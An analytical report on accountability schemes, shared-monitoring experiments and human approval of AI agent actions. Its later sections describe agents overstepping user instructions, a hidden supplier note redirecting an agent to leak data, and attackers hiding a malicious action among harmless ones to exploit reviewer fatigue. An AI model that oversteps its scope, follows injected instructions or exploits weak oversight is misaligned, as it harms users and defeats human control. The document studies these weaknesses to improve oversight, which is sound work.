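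The government could point out that Parliament had deliberately made one person accountable. According to New Law Journal's *Employment* (2011), the court accepted that the Act gave one individual ultimate responsibility, but held that this person keeps the protections the law has long given to accountable office-holders.

Those protections also have a practical use, because an employer that dismisses the named person before hearing them may never learn what they knew, what they had asked for or who had refused it. The threat of instant dismissal could discourage capable people from taking such a post, or lead those who do take it to keep written proof that each decision was someone else's. The inspectors told Balls that there had been "a lot of 'finger-pointing'" by Shoesmith at her deputy, so having one accountable director had not ended the argument over who was responsible.

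### Scotland's named person and the right to know

Scotland went furthest in giving the named person information. Part 4 of the Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 would have given a named person to every child and to pupils who stayed at school past 18. Health boards would have provided the named person for children below school age, and councils would have done so for most older children.

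The UK Supreme Court's leading judgment in *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate* (Hale, Reed and Hodge, 2016) describes how the named person role was meant to work. The named person could advise the child or parents, help them get a service, and raise a matter with a public body, but could not compel a family to accept anything. The government wanted named persons to notice small problems early, and ministers argued that this required access to concerns well below the level of significant harm.

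The Act therefore required a long list of public bodies, from councils to the ambulance service, to pass information to the organisation that provided the named person. The body holding the information had to consider whether it was likely to be relevant to the named person's work, whether it ought to be shared, and whether sharing it would prejudice a criminal case. The body could decide that it ought to be shared only if the likely benefit to the child's wellbeing outweighed any likely harm to it. It had to share information that passed these tests, even if doing so breached a duty of confidentiality.

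These tests relied heavily on the word "wellbeing", which the Act did not define. Instead, the Act listed eight factors, including whether a child was "achieving" and "included", and the judges called some of them notably vague. The Act also left other legal restrictions on disclosure in place, so a teacher would have had to read it alongside data protection law to know what information to share.

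Four charities and three parents brought the challenge (Matrix Legal Support Service, 2016, *New Judgment*). They argued broadly that appointing a named person without the parents' consent violated their right to private and family life, and more narrowly that the information-sharing rules did so (Scottish Legal News, *Scottish government's information sharing provisions in Named Person scheme*).

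The court ruled unanimously that the information-sharing rules were beyond the Scottish Parliament's powers because they could in practice interfere disproportionately with the rights of many children and parents (New Law Journal, *Human rights*, 2016). It did not object to the scheme's aim, and Masson and Brown (2016), in *Big brother or benign assistance*, stress that it recognised the scheme's benign intent.

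Ministers spent three years trying to repair the scheme with a new law and a code of practice on sharing information. An expert panel advised them not to pursue a binding code, according to Holyrood's *John Swinney officially scraps named person plan*. In September 2019 the deputy first minister, John Swinney, dropped the proposed law and announced that the government would repeal the compulsory scheme, as Scottish Legal News' *Scottish government admits defeat over Named Person scheme* reports. Voluntary versions continued where councils and health boards wanted to offer them and parents wanted them.

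The nearest thing to evidence of results is a pilot that began in the Highland council area in 2006. According to the Scottish Government's draft guidance, which the judges quote, the pilot led to fewer referrals to the official who handles compulsory measures and fewer children on the child protection register. Falling numbers could mean that children were safer or that staff were referring fewer of those in danger. The pilot also introduced common procedures for sharing concerns, so the benefits may have come from those.

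The single agency or structure that the Southport Inquiry proposed for dangerous young people will need other services' records, and a law that compels disclosure will face the same kind of challenge that led to the ruling. That law should be easier to defend, because it would cover far fewer children and the danger would be much more serious than a concern about wellbeing.

### What each person received besides the name

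These schemes gave their named people very different amounts of time, information and power.

| Named person | Time | Information | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable GP, 2014 | No protected time and no change to booking | The practice's existing records | Nothing new |
| Family help lead practitioner | Continuing work with the family, under caseload pressure | More regular contact with other agencies, though uneven | Coordinates support |
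| Lead child protection practitioner | No cases to hold, according to national guidance | Police and health staff in the same team, where teams are established | Oversees decisions about significant harm but can't compel the police to investigate |
| Director of children's services (Haringey) | Daily safeguarding work went to a deputy | Mostly through the deputy and other managers | In charge of the council's services but not of the police or health |
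| Scottish named person, as planned | Part of an existing professional job | A legal duty on public bodies to disclose, which the court rejected | Could advise and raise concerns |

The best evidence is about the named GP scheme, which changed the least and gave the doctor almost nothing besides the name. Two large studies show that it did not improve continuity of care. The lead child protection practitioner has a better chance of making a difference, but nobody has published a measurement of that role's effect. The compulsory Scottish scheme never came into force. The GP studies therefore don't prove that naming one person fails in general, and there is too little evidence to assume that adding time and information would make it work.

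The difference between the two English schemes also affects how much work each takes to introduce. Practices could comply with the GP rule by sending a letter, and within three months they had told almost 80 per cent of the patients aged 75 to 85 in the Barker study. The pathfinder areas have had to reorganise teams, move staff and agree who makes which decision, and more than two years after the first areas began, some leaders still weren't sure what one of the two named people was supposed to do. To find out which part matters, a government could name someone without protected time in some areas and with it in others, before extending either approach to the whole country.

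## Laboratory experiments on shared monitoring and accountability

In a laboratory, researchers can change how many people watch a machine and keep everything else the same. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have done this to study social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when a group gets the credit for the result.

### Two people at one control panel

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 volunteers, nearly all students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each had three jobs at once. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to exchange coolant, and supervised an automated system that reported on one reaction chamber after another. To verify a report fully, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Skipping the check left more time for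 the other jobs.

Some volunteers worked alone. Others were told that the person at the next desk was supervising the same automated system and only the pair's joint result would count. The system made no mistakes during the 48-minute session, so the researchers counted checks rather than failures caught. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, and people who shared the job checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125 different reports.

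The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). An experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of 13 reports, so the result is weak evidence that the second person added nothing. The trend over time is more worrying. Pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of 12 blocks, but most of their advantage then disappeared as people working alone improved and those sharing the job got worse.

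People who shared the job knew that they weren't solely responsible, but they reported about as much motivation as those who didn't share it. An organisation that surveyed its overseers about their motivation would not have noticed that they were checking less.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, which counted the failures people found as well as the checks they made. People who shared the monitoring and expected to hear only a team result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and each pair together did no better than one person. When pairs expected to hear how each member had done, each member monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better than one person.

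This is stronger evidence for individual feedback than for a single overseer, because the best arrangement in the experiments had two monitors. However, the experiments had no separate group of people who worked alone and expected feedback, so feedback might have improved solo monitoring too.

The experiments also didn't test a situation that matters for a named overseer, in which one person has the main responsibility but several colleagues could still notice a problem. The Berlin volunteers worked either alone or with a partner who had equal responsibility, so the results can't show whether colleagues relax because someone else has been named as responsible, as the police seem to have done in Peter Connelly's case.

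### When a second monitor is worth having

A pair can lose its advantage over one person if each member catches fewer failures than they would alone. Suppose a person working alone catches a share *p* of failures, and each of two people sharing the job catches only 0.75*p*. If their misses are independent, both miss a failure with probability (1 − 0.75*p*)², so the pair catches 1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)² = 1.5*p* − 0.5625*p*². The pair catches more than one person alone only if *p* is below 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

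For example, if one person working alone catches 60 per cent of failures, each of two people sharing the task catches 45 per cent and together they catch about 70 per cent, so the second person helps even though both are less vigilant. If one person alone catches 95 per cent, each of the two catches about 71 per cent and together they catch 92 per cent, so adding a colleague raises the share of failures missed from 5 per cent to 8 per cent.

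The better a lone monitor is, the less two people sharing the job can slacken before the benefit of sharing disappears. If a lone monitor catches half the failures, each sharer can do up to 41 per cent worse before the pair catches fewer failures than the lone monitor would. If the lone monitor catches 99 per cent, the limit is 9 per cent.

In the 2016 experiment, lone volunteers checked 78 per cent of reports, well below the 89 per cent threshold. The formula predicts that a pair should then cover about 83 per cent, and the pairs covered 87. Their advantage was therefore consistent with the formula, though not statistically significant. Two people who each kept up the lone volunteers' rate would have covered about 95 per cent, so the pairs lost roughly half of what the second person could have added because they slackened.

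The pairs in the 2018 experiments did no better than one person. If the formula held for them, people working alone must have caught at least about 89 per cent of failures. If they caught fewer, either the partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect the gain from a second person.

In practice, two people checking the same work may well miss the same errors. If six errors in ten are obvious and nobody can spot the other four, two diligent people will catch no more than one would. Similarly, two radiologists who use the same AI tool may both miss what it fails to flag.

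Adding more people can make a team less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but beyond that reliability declines and eventually falls below that of one person.

### Checking after someone else

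In many workplaces, a second person checks the work after the first has finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement with simulated mammograms. Volunteers searched 320 grainy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and tried not to confuse it with F.

In the first experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for people working alone, and neither member of the pair searched less carefully than a person working alone. The pair also spent about twice as long on each image (15.3 seconds, compared with 8.0). Nobody tested whether one person with twice the time would have done as well, which matters to an organisation choosing between a second overseer and more protected time for the first.

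In the second experiment, Cymek showed second inspectors scripted marks presented as the first inspector's. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session and missed every target in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. But second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone, either in time spent or in targets found during the last quarter.

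Two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), which Cymek summarises, found a larger effect. Volunteers checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. They checked substantially less and found fewer defects when they could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker, but did not cut back when those verdicts were hidden. Despite the reduced checking, pairs in both experiments found more defects than one person did.

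Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain the stronger effect, although the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. In another study she describes, people reviewing a document spent less time and missed more errors when a reliable colleague had already checked it, but not when an unreliable one had. The second checkers were adjusting to their colleague's record, which is reasonable except when a usually reliable colleague checks poorly.

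These results support the EU's requirement that the two people who verify a biometric match do so separately. An employer can get much of the benefit of a second person by hiding the first person's answer until the second has recorded their own.

### When the first checker is a machine

An overseer of an AI system usually can't work this way, because their job is to check the system's output. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar arrangement with an industrial robot arm. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Those working with the robot saw it mark every defect correctly in the first three of four blocks, then miss five of the 24 defects in the last block.

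People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people who had worked alone throughout found 4.2. Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each picture, took about the same time, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think that those working with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

The evidence for this difference is not strong. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029, but their test statistic implies about 0.07 if one allows for a difference in either direction. They had predicted the direction in advance. The researchers also scripted the robot's inspection, which was only a pretence.

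People working with the robot still found far more defects than people working alone, about 98 per cent compared with about 80 per cent. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the whole session, and its human partners found an average of 3.3 of the other five. If those partners had been as attentive as the people working alone, they would have missed an average of 0.8 defects instead of 1.7. A deployer that looks only at the combined accuracy would see a large improvement and might not notice that its human check had weakened.

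The robot study doesn't separate social loafing from automation bias. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues combine the two ideas under the name "algorithmic loafing" in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*. The distinction matters for the remedy, because making someone solely responsible might reduce loafing but does not by itself make them doubt the machine.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on automation bias in which 80 students flew simulated flights. An automated aid warned half of them about gauges in the danger zone and other events that needed a response, but it gave no warning of six such events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students who had never had one missed 0.2. The aid still improved overall performance from 84 to 89 correct responses in 100. Students who said the aid let them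 off-load responsibility tended to miss more events.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two. Both students in a crew were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The crews missed as many events as the students working alone and followed the aid's false instructions just as often.

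Students who learned about the typical mistakes people make with automation followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid did not flag them. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect. Under the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but in this experiment, teaching students about such mistakes did not help them notice problems the aid missed.

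The knee-scan trial that Bauer cites tested medical AI on clinicians instead of students, and each clinician worked both with and without AI help. The trial attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI help to automation bias. That share doesn't show that the AI made diagnosis worse. In a hypothetical case, a clinician makes 20 errors without AI and 11 with it, five of the 11 from following the AI's wrong advice. Automation bias then accounts for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI, although the AI has nearly halved the total.

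The trial also did not vary who was responsible for the diagnosis. Studies of people approving the actions of current AI agents, including one with 1,053 testers, more closely resemble the work of a named overseer.

### What people have to answer for

Telling people they are accountable doesn't always make them more careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference.

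The pilots' own sense of accountability was more closely related to their behavior. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. This is a correlation, and careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. If so, an employer could increase checking by choosing careful people, but not by writing accountability into everyone's job description.

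Other experiments found that imposed accountability did help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer errors of automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

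The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock offered an explanation for such mixed results in their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability leads to careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will need to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, interested in both accuracy and how they reached the judgement, and entitled to ask for an explanation. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear.

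When people know the views of the audience they must answer to, they tend to move towards those views. An overseer whose director has publicly championed an AI tool, for example, knows which answer will be welcome. When people don't learn that they must explain a decision until after they have committed to it, they tend to defend it. An overseer who has to account for their work only after a serious incident has already made the decisions in question, and has good reason to look for arguments that support them.

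The feedback experiments in Berlin came closer to the helpful conditions, because the monitors knew that someone would examine their individual performance. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier version with 46 participants. Expecting such feedback reduced the drop in checking among people who shared the job, but did not eliminate it.

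An organisation could imitate this by regularly picking a few of an overseer's ordinary decisions, even when nothing has gone wrong, and asking how the overseer checked the output. It would need logs of what the overseer looked at and a reviewer who understands the system, and entering a name in a register provides neither. An organisation with several overseers could review each of them in the same way.

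### From the laboratory to the hospital ward

Most of these experiments lasted 48 to 90 minutes, and the volunteers received about 20 euros or course credit. Nobody could lose a job or harm a patient. Failures also came far more often than they do with a good AI system, whose overseer may go weeks without seeing one.

The effects could be larger or smaller in real work. The robot researchers told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that loafing is harder to produce in a laboratory because volunteers know they are being watched. Onnasch expects people to lose more motivation over longer shifts with little feedback. But professionals who fear for their patients or their careers may be more careful than students looking for the letter E.

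In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial from March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared simulated doses that contained planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair whose members checked the dose separately. Pairs detected 78 per cent of the errors, compared with 66 per cent for nurses checking alone, but took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines.

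Three of the experiments allow a comparison between what a pair achieved and what the arithmetic predicts from the results of people working alone.

| Task | One person alone | Pair, if both kept up that rate | Pair, if each did 25% worse | Pair, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room: reports fully checked | 78% | 95% | 83% | 87% |
| Image search, marks hidden: targets found | 40% | 64% | 51% | 71% |
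| Medicines: errors detected | 66% | 89% | 75% | 78% |

Pairs of control-room volunteers and pairs of nurses did much worse than two fully independent checkers would have, while pairs of image searchers did slightly better. Loafing does not account for the whole shortfall, because some errors are hard for everyone and both members of a pair will miss them. In all three experiments, pairs still did better on average than one person.

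The results for nurses differed greatly by experience. Experienced nurses detected 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent in pairs. Those with less than five years' experience detected 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses also did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, so they seem to have relied on the second nurse. But even with loafing at the rate seen in Berlin, their pairs would have detected more errors than one nurse, so perhaps some second checkers also deferred to the first, or both nurses missed the same errors.

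Other studies of double checks also give mixed evidence. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, also found that pairs of nurses caught more errors in a simulation, but still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found the evidence insufficient. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double checks to fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

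For *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most nurses followed the rule requiring a double check, but they rarely did it independently. For instance, one nurse might tell the other the answer first. Checks that weren't independent made little difference to how often errors happened or how serious they were.

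When nurses did a double check that the hospital did not require, errors were rarer and less serious. Those nurses may have had more time or been more careful to begin with. If so, making the check compulsory might bring no benefit.

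## People asked to approve what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents pause before a risky step and ask the user to allow or deny it. The user usually answers alone, unlike the nurses and the Berlin volunteers, who had partners to rely on. This makes the user a sole overseer who is clearly responsible for the decision. But the requests can come so often that the user stops reading them.

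### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals had this problem first, and doctors still override most of the warnings from their prescribing software. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, override rates for drug interaction alerts ranged from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives recent figures from a specialist hospital that grades its alerts. Reminders, the mildest grade, stopped the prescription only about 1 per cent of the time (517 of 52,146), while warnings stopped it 54 per cent of the time and mandatory alerts 97 per cent.

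A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. One medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the danger that overriding becomes a habit and doctors overlook the few alerts that matter. Override rates can't show how often that happens, because they count sensible overrides and bad ones together. A researcher can measure it by planting a request that nobody should approve.

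### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

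Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and did equally well throughout a session.

The decline looks like fatigue, but part of it may reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly also get through more requests. Fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate is low, because even testers who had just started approved the dangerous command about five times in six.

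Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with months of work on the machine might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated have an extra reason to pay attention.

The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a useless classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic's earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. It reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

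In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so people may still be reading them carefully. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they can be critical when they have something substantial to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

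Many people had already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

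In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people to confirm an agent's actions doesn't keep them safe. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

Auto mode has since become the default mode on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice assumes people would review these changes much better than the testers did in the study, which did not examine whether they would.

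### Why people did better in other experiments

In two other experiments, people refused far more of the bad requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes one in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action refused about 60 per cent of the ones that went too far.

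In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests.

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but bad requests were more common in two of them, making up half of the requests in one and over a third in the other. Someone who has just seen two suspicious requests has good reason to read the next one. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, and some had approved more than 50 requests before it appeared. The overseer of a fairly reliable agent is in a similar position, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably the better guide to that job.

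### Approvals that don't show what will happen

An attentive person can also approve something harmful because the request doesn't reveal the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Missing or poorly informed review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a request for approval gave the user too little information to judge it. Some reports involved both.

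A request to run the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A build command can also start a hidden script that copies the user's passwords. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in its survey.

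Like the child protection reviews, these reports leave out the cases that ended well, so they can't show what share of approvals ends badly. The person approving was seldom the only weak point in the reported cases. The AI model's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and the software around the model was a factor in 218.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people judge an agent's requests. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the detailed invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem. People with an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. When the screen restated the user's instructions and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved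 24 per cent.

Most of this improvement came from giving people the facts. A full log in time order brought unsafe approvals down to 33 per cent, and the further gain from spelling out the effect could be due to chance. The better screen doubled the typical decision time, from about 16 to 33 seconds. That is manageable for 12 requests, but someone answering 200 a day would need nearly two hours. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with it, 86 per cent instead of 92.

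### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

These experiments lasted minutes or hours. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had written and submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers could approve the changes, comment or ask for corrections. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

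The approval rate rose with experience, from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of the reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent.

The agents may have got better, since all the main ones received updates that year. Yu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. The code changes didn't get smaller, and approvals of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months. That fall rules out a general loosening of standards, but the AI code may still have improved.

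They also treat the drop in comments as a sign of less careful inspection, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog. Counting the faults in the approved code would settle the question, but the researchers had no such data. The reviewers were doing real work, unlike Anthropic's testers, but nobody knows which of their approvals were mistakes.

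### Approving less and interrupting more

Instead of approving each action, a user can let an agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users shift towards this approach as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

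Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and intervening when it matters. If so, low attention to approval requests makes the loss of oversight look larger than it is. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that they don't intervene much more often.

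Most interruptions also don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real coding sessions, found that users interrupted only 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of Claude Code's turns but objected to the agent's response after about 46 per cent of prompts. Objecting afterwards is enough to get bad code rewritten, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

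### When more requests make oversight worse

If attention runs out, asking a person to check more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a simple model. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above some threshold to a human reviewer. The others go ahead automatically. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

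r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the request's place in the queue and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each request. It is 30 per cent at the 60th (1 − 0.02 × 35) and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. The risk scores are useful but imperfect, so the 25 actions with the highest scores include eight of the dangerous ones, and the top 40 include nine. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

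| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions never sent | Expected misses by the reviewer | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending every request to the reviewer lets through almost three times as many dangerous actions as sending only the 40 riskiest. A reviewer who sees only ten requests is fully alert, but half of the dangerous actions never reach them.

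In the example, splitting the 100 requests evenly between two overseers instead of giving them all to one reduces the expected number let through from 4.4 to 1.3, slightly better than the table's best result for one person. Each request still has exactly one person responsible for it, which avoids the loafing seen in the Berlin experiments.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. In the model, an attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the program sends 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success.

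These are simulations, and over-asking does harm in them because they assume that reviewers tire. Turan did not measure the fatigue curve on people. The simulations also assume that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is far too generous if Anthropic's testers are typical. If reviewers instead caught 17 per cent of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5 per cent afterwards, someone who saw the riskiest 40 actions in the example would catch about 1.5 of the ten dangerous ones, and someone who saw all 100 would catch 1.1. Sending fewer requests would still help, but at least eight of the ten would get through either way, so overload would be a smaller problem than how few dangerous actions reviewers catch even when fresh.

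### Fewer requests, plans and machine screening

The model's obvious lesson is to send people fewer but riskier items. Some hospital evidence supports this. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, software warned about certain painkillers only when a patient's genes affected how the body processes them. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of these alerts, far below the usual rate for drug-interaction alerts.

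Yan's experiment is less encouraging. For 44 of the participants, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared with 40 per cent among participants who saw all 18 requests. Removing the routine requests did not make people any better at judging the rest, perhaps because 18 requests were too few to tire them.

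Someone also has to decide which actions are risky. Turan's program could send the reviewer every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones. It would work better for an agent whose dangerous actions look different from its ordinary ones.

Another proposal is to have people approve a whole plan instead of each step. Users reject plans much more often than single steps, which suggests that they read the plans, although a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. The main objection is that the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In the invoice example, the agent copied the detailed rows because of instructions hidden in a supplier's note. It read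 the note partway through the job, so a plan approved at the start would have looked fine.

Zhong and colleagues move the review to the end with YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight, and in the other three the changes waited for the user's decision. This works for deleted or overwritten files, but it can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, so the system still has to ask the user in advance about sensitive files. The final review can also be long, and a tired user may accept all the changes at once.

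The strongest numerical evidence supports machine screening, but the results depend on the kind of danger. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of actions that exceeded the user's permission. Claude Code's checker did best, but it still approved 13 of 24 such actions.

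Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas these actions mostly looked ordinary. For instance, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose files it could delete, and it proposed deleting a colleague's files too. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the rules and repeated the test, the checkers approved 8 to 26 per cent of the actions, down from 67 to 92 per cent. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

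An overseer might therefore achieve more by setting limits in advance than by approving actions one at a time. But people don't find that easy. Yan asked 35 participants to set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions the system asked them about, more than either of the other groups. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, wrote specific rules for each kind of task and already knew the right answers.

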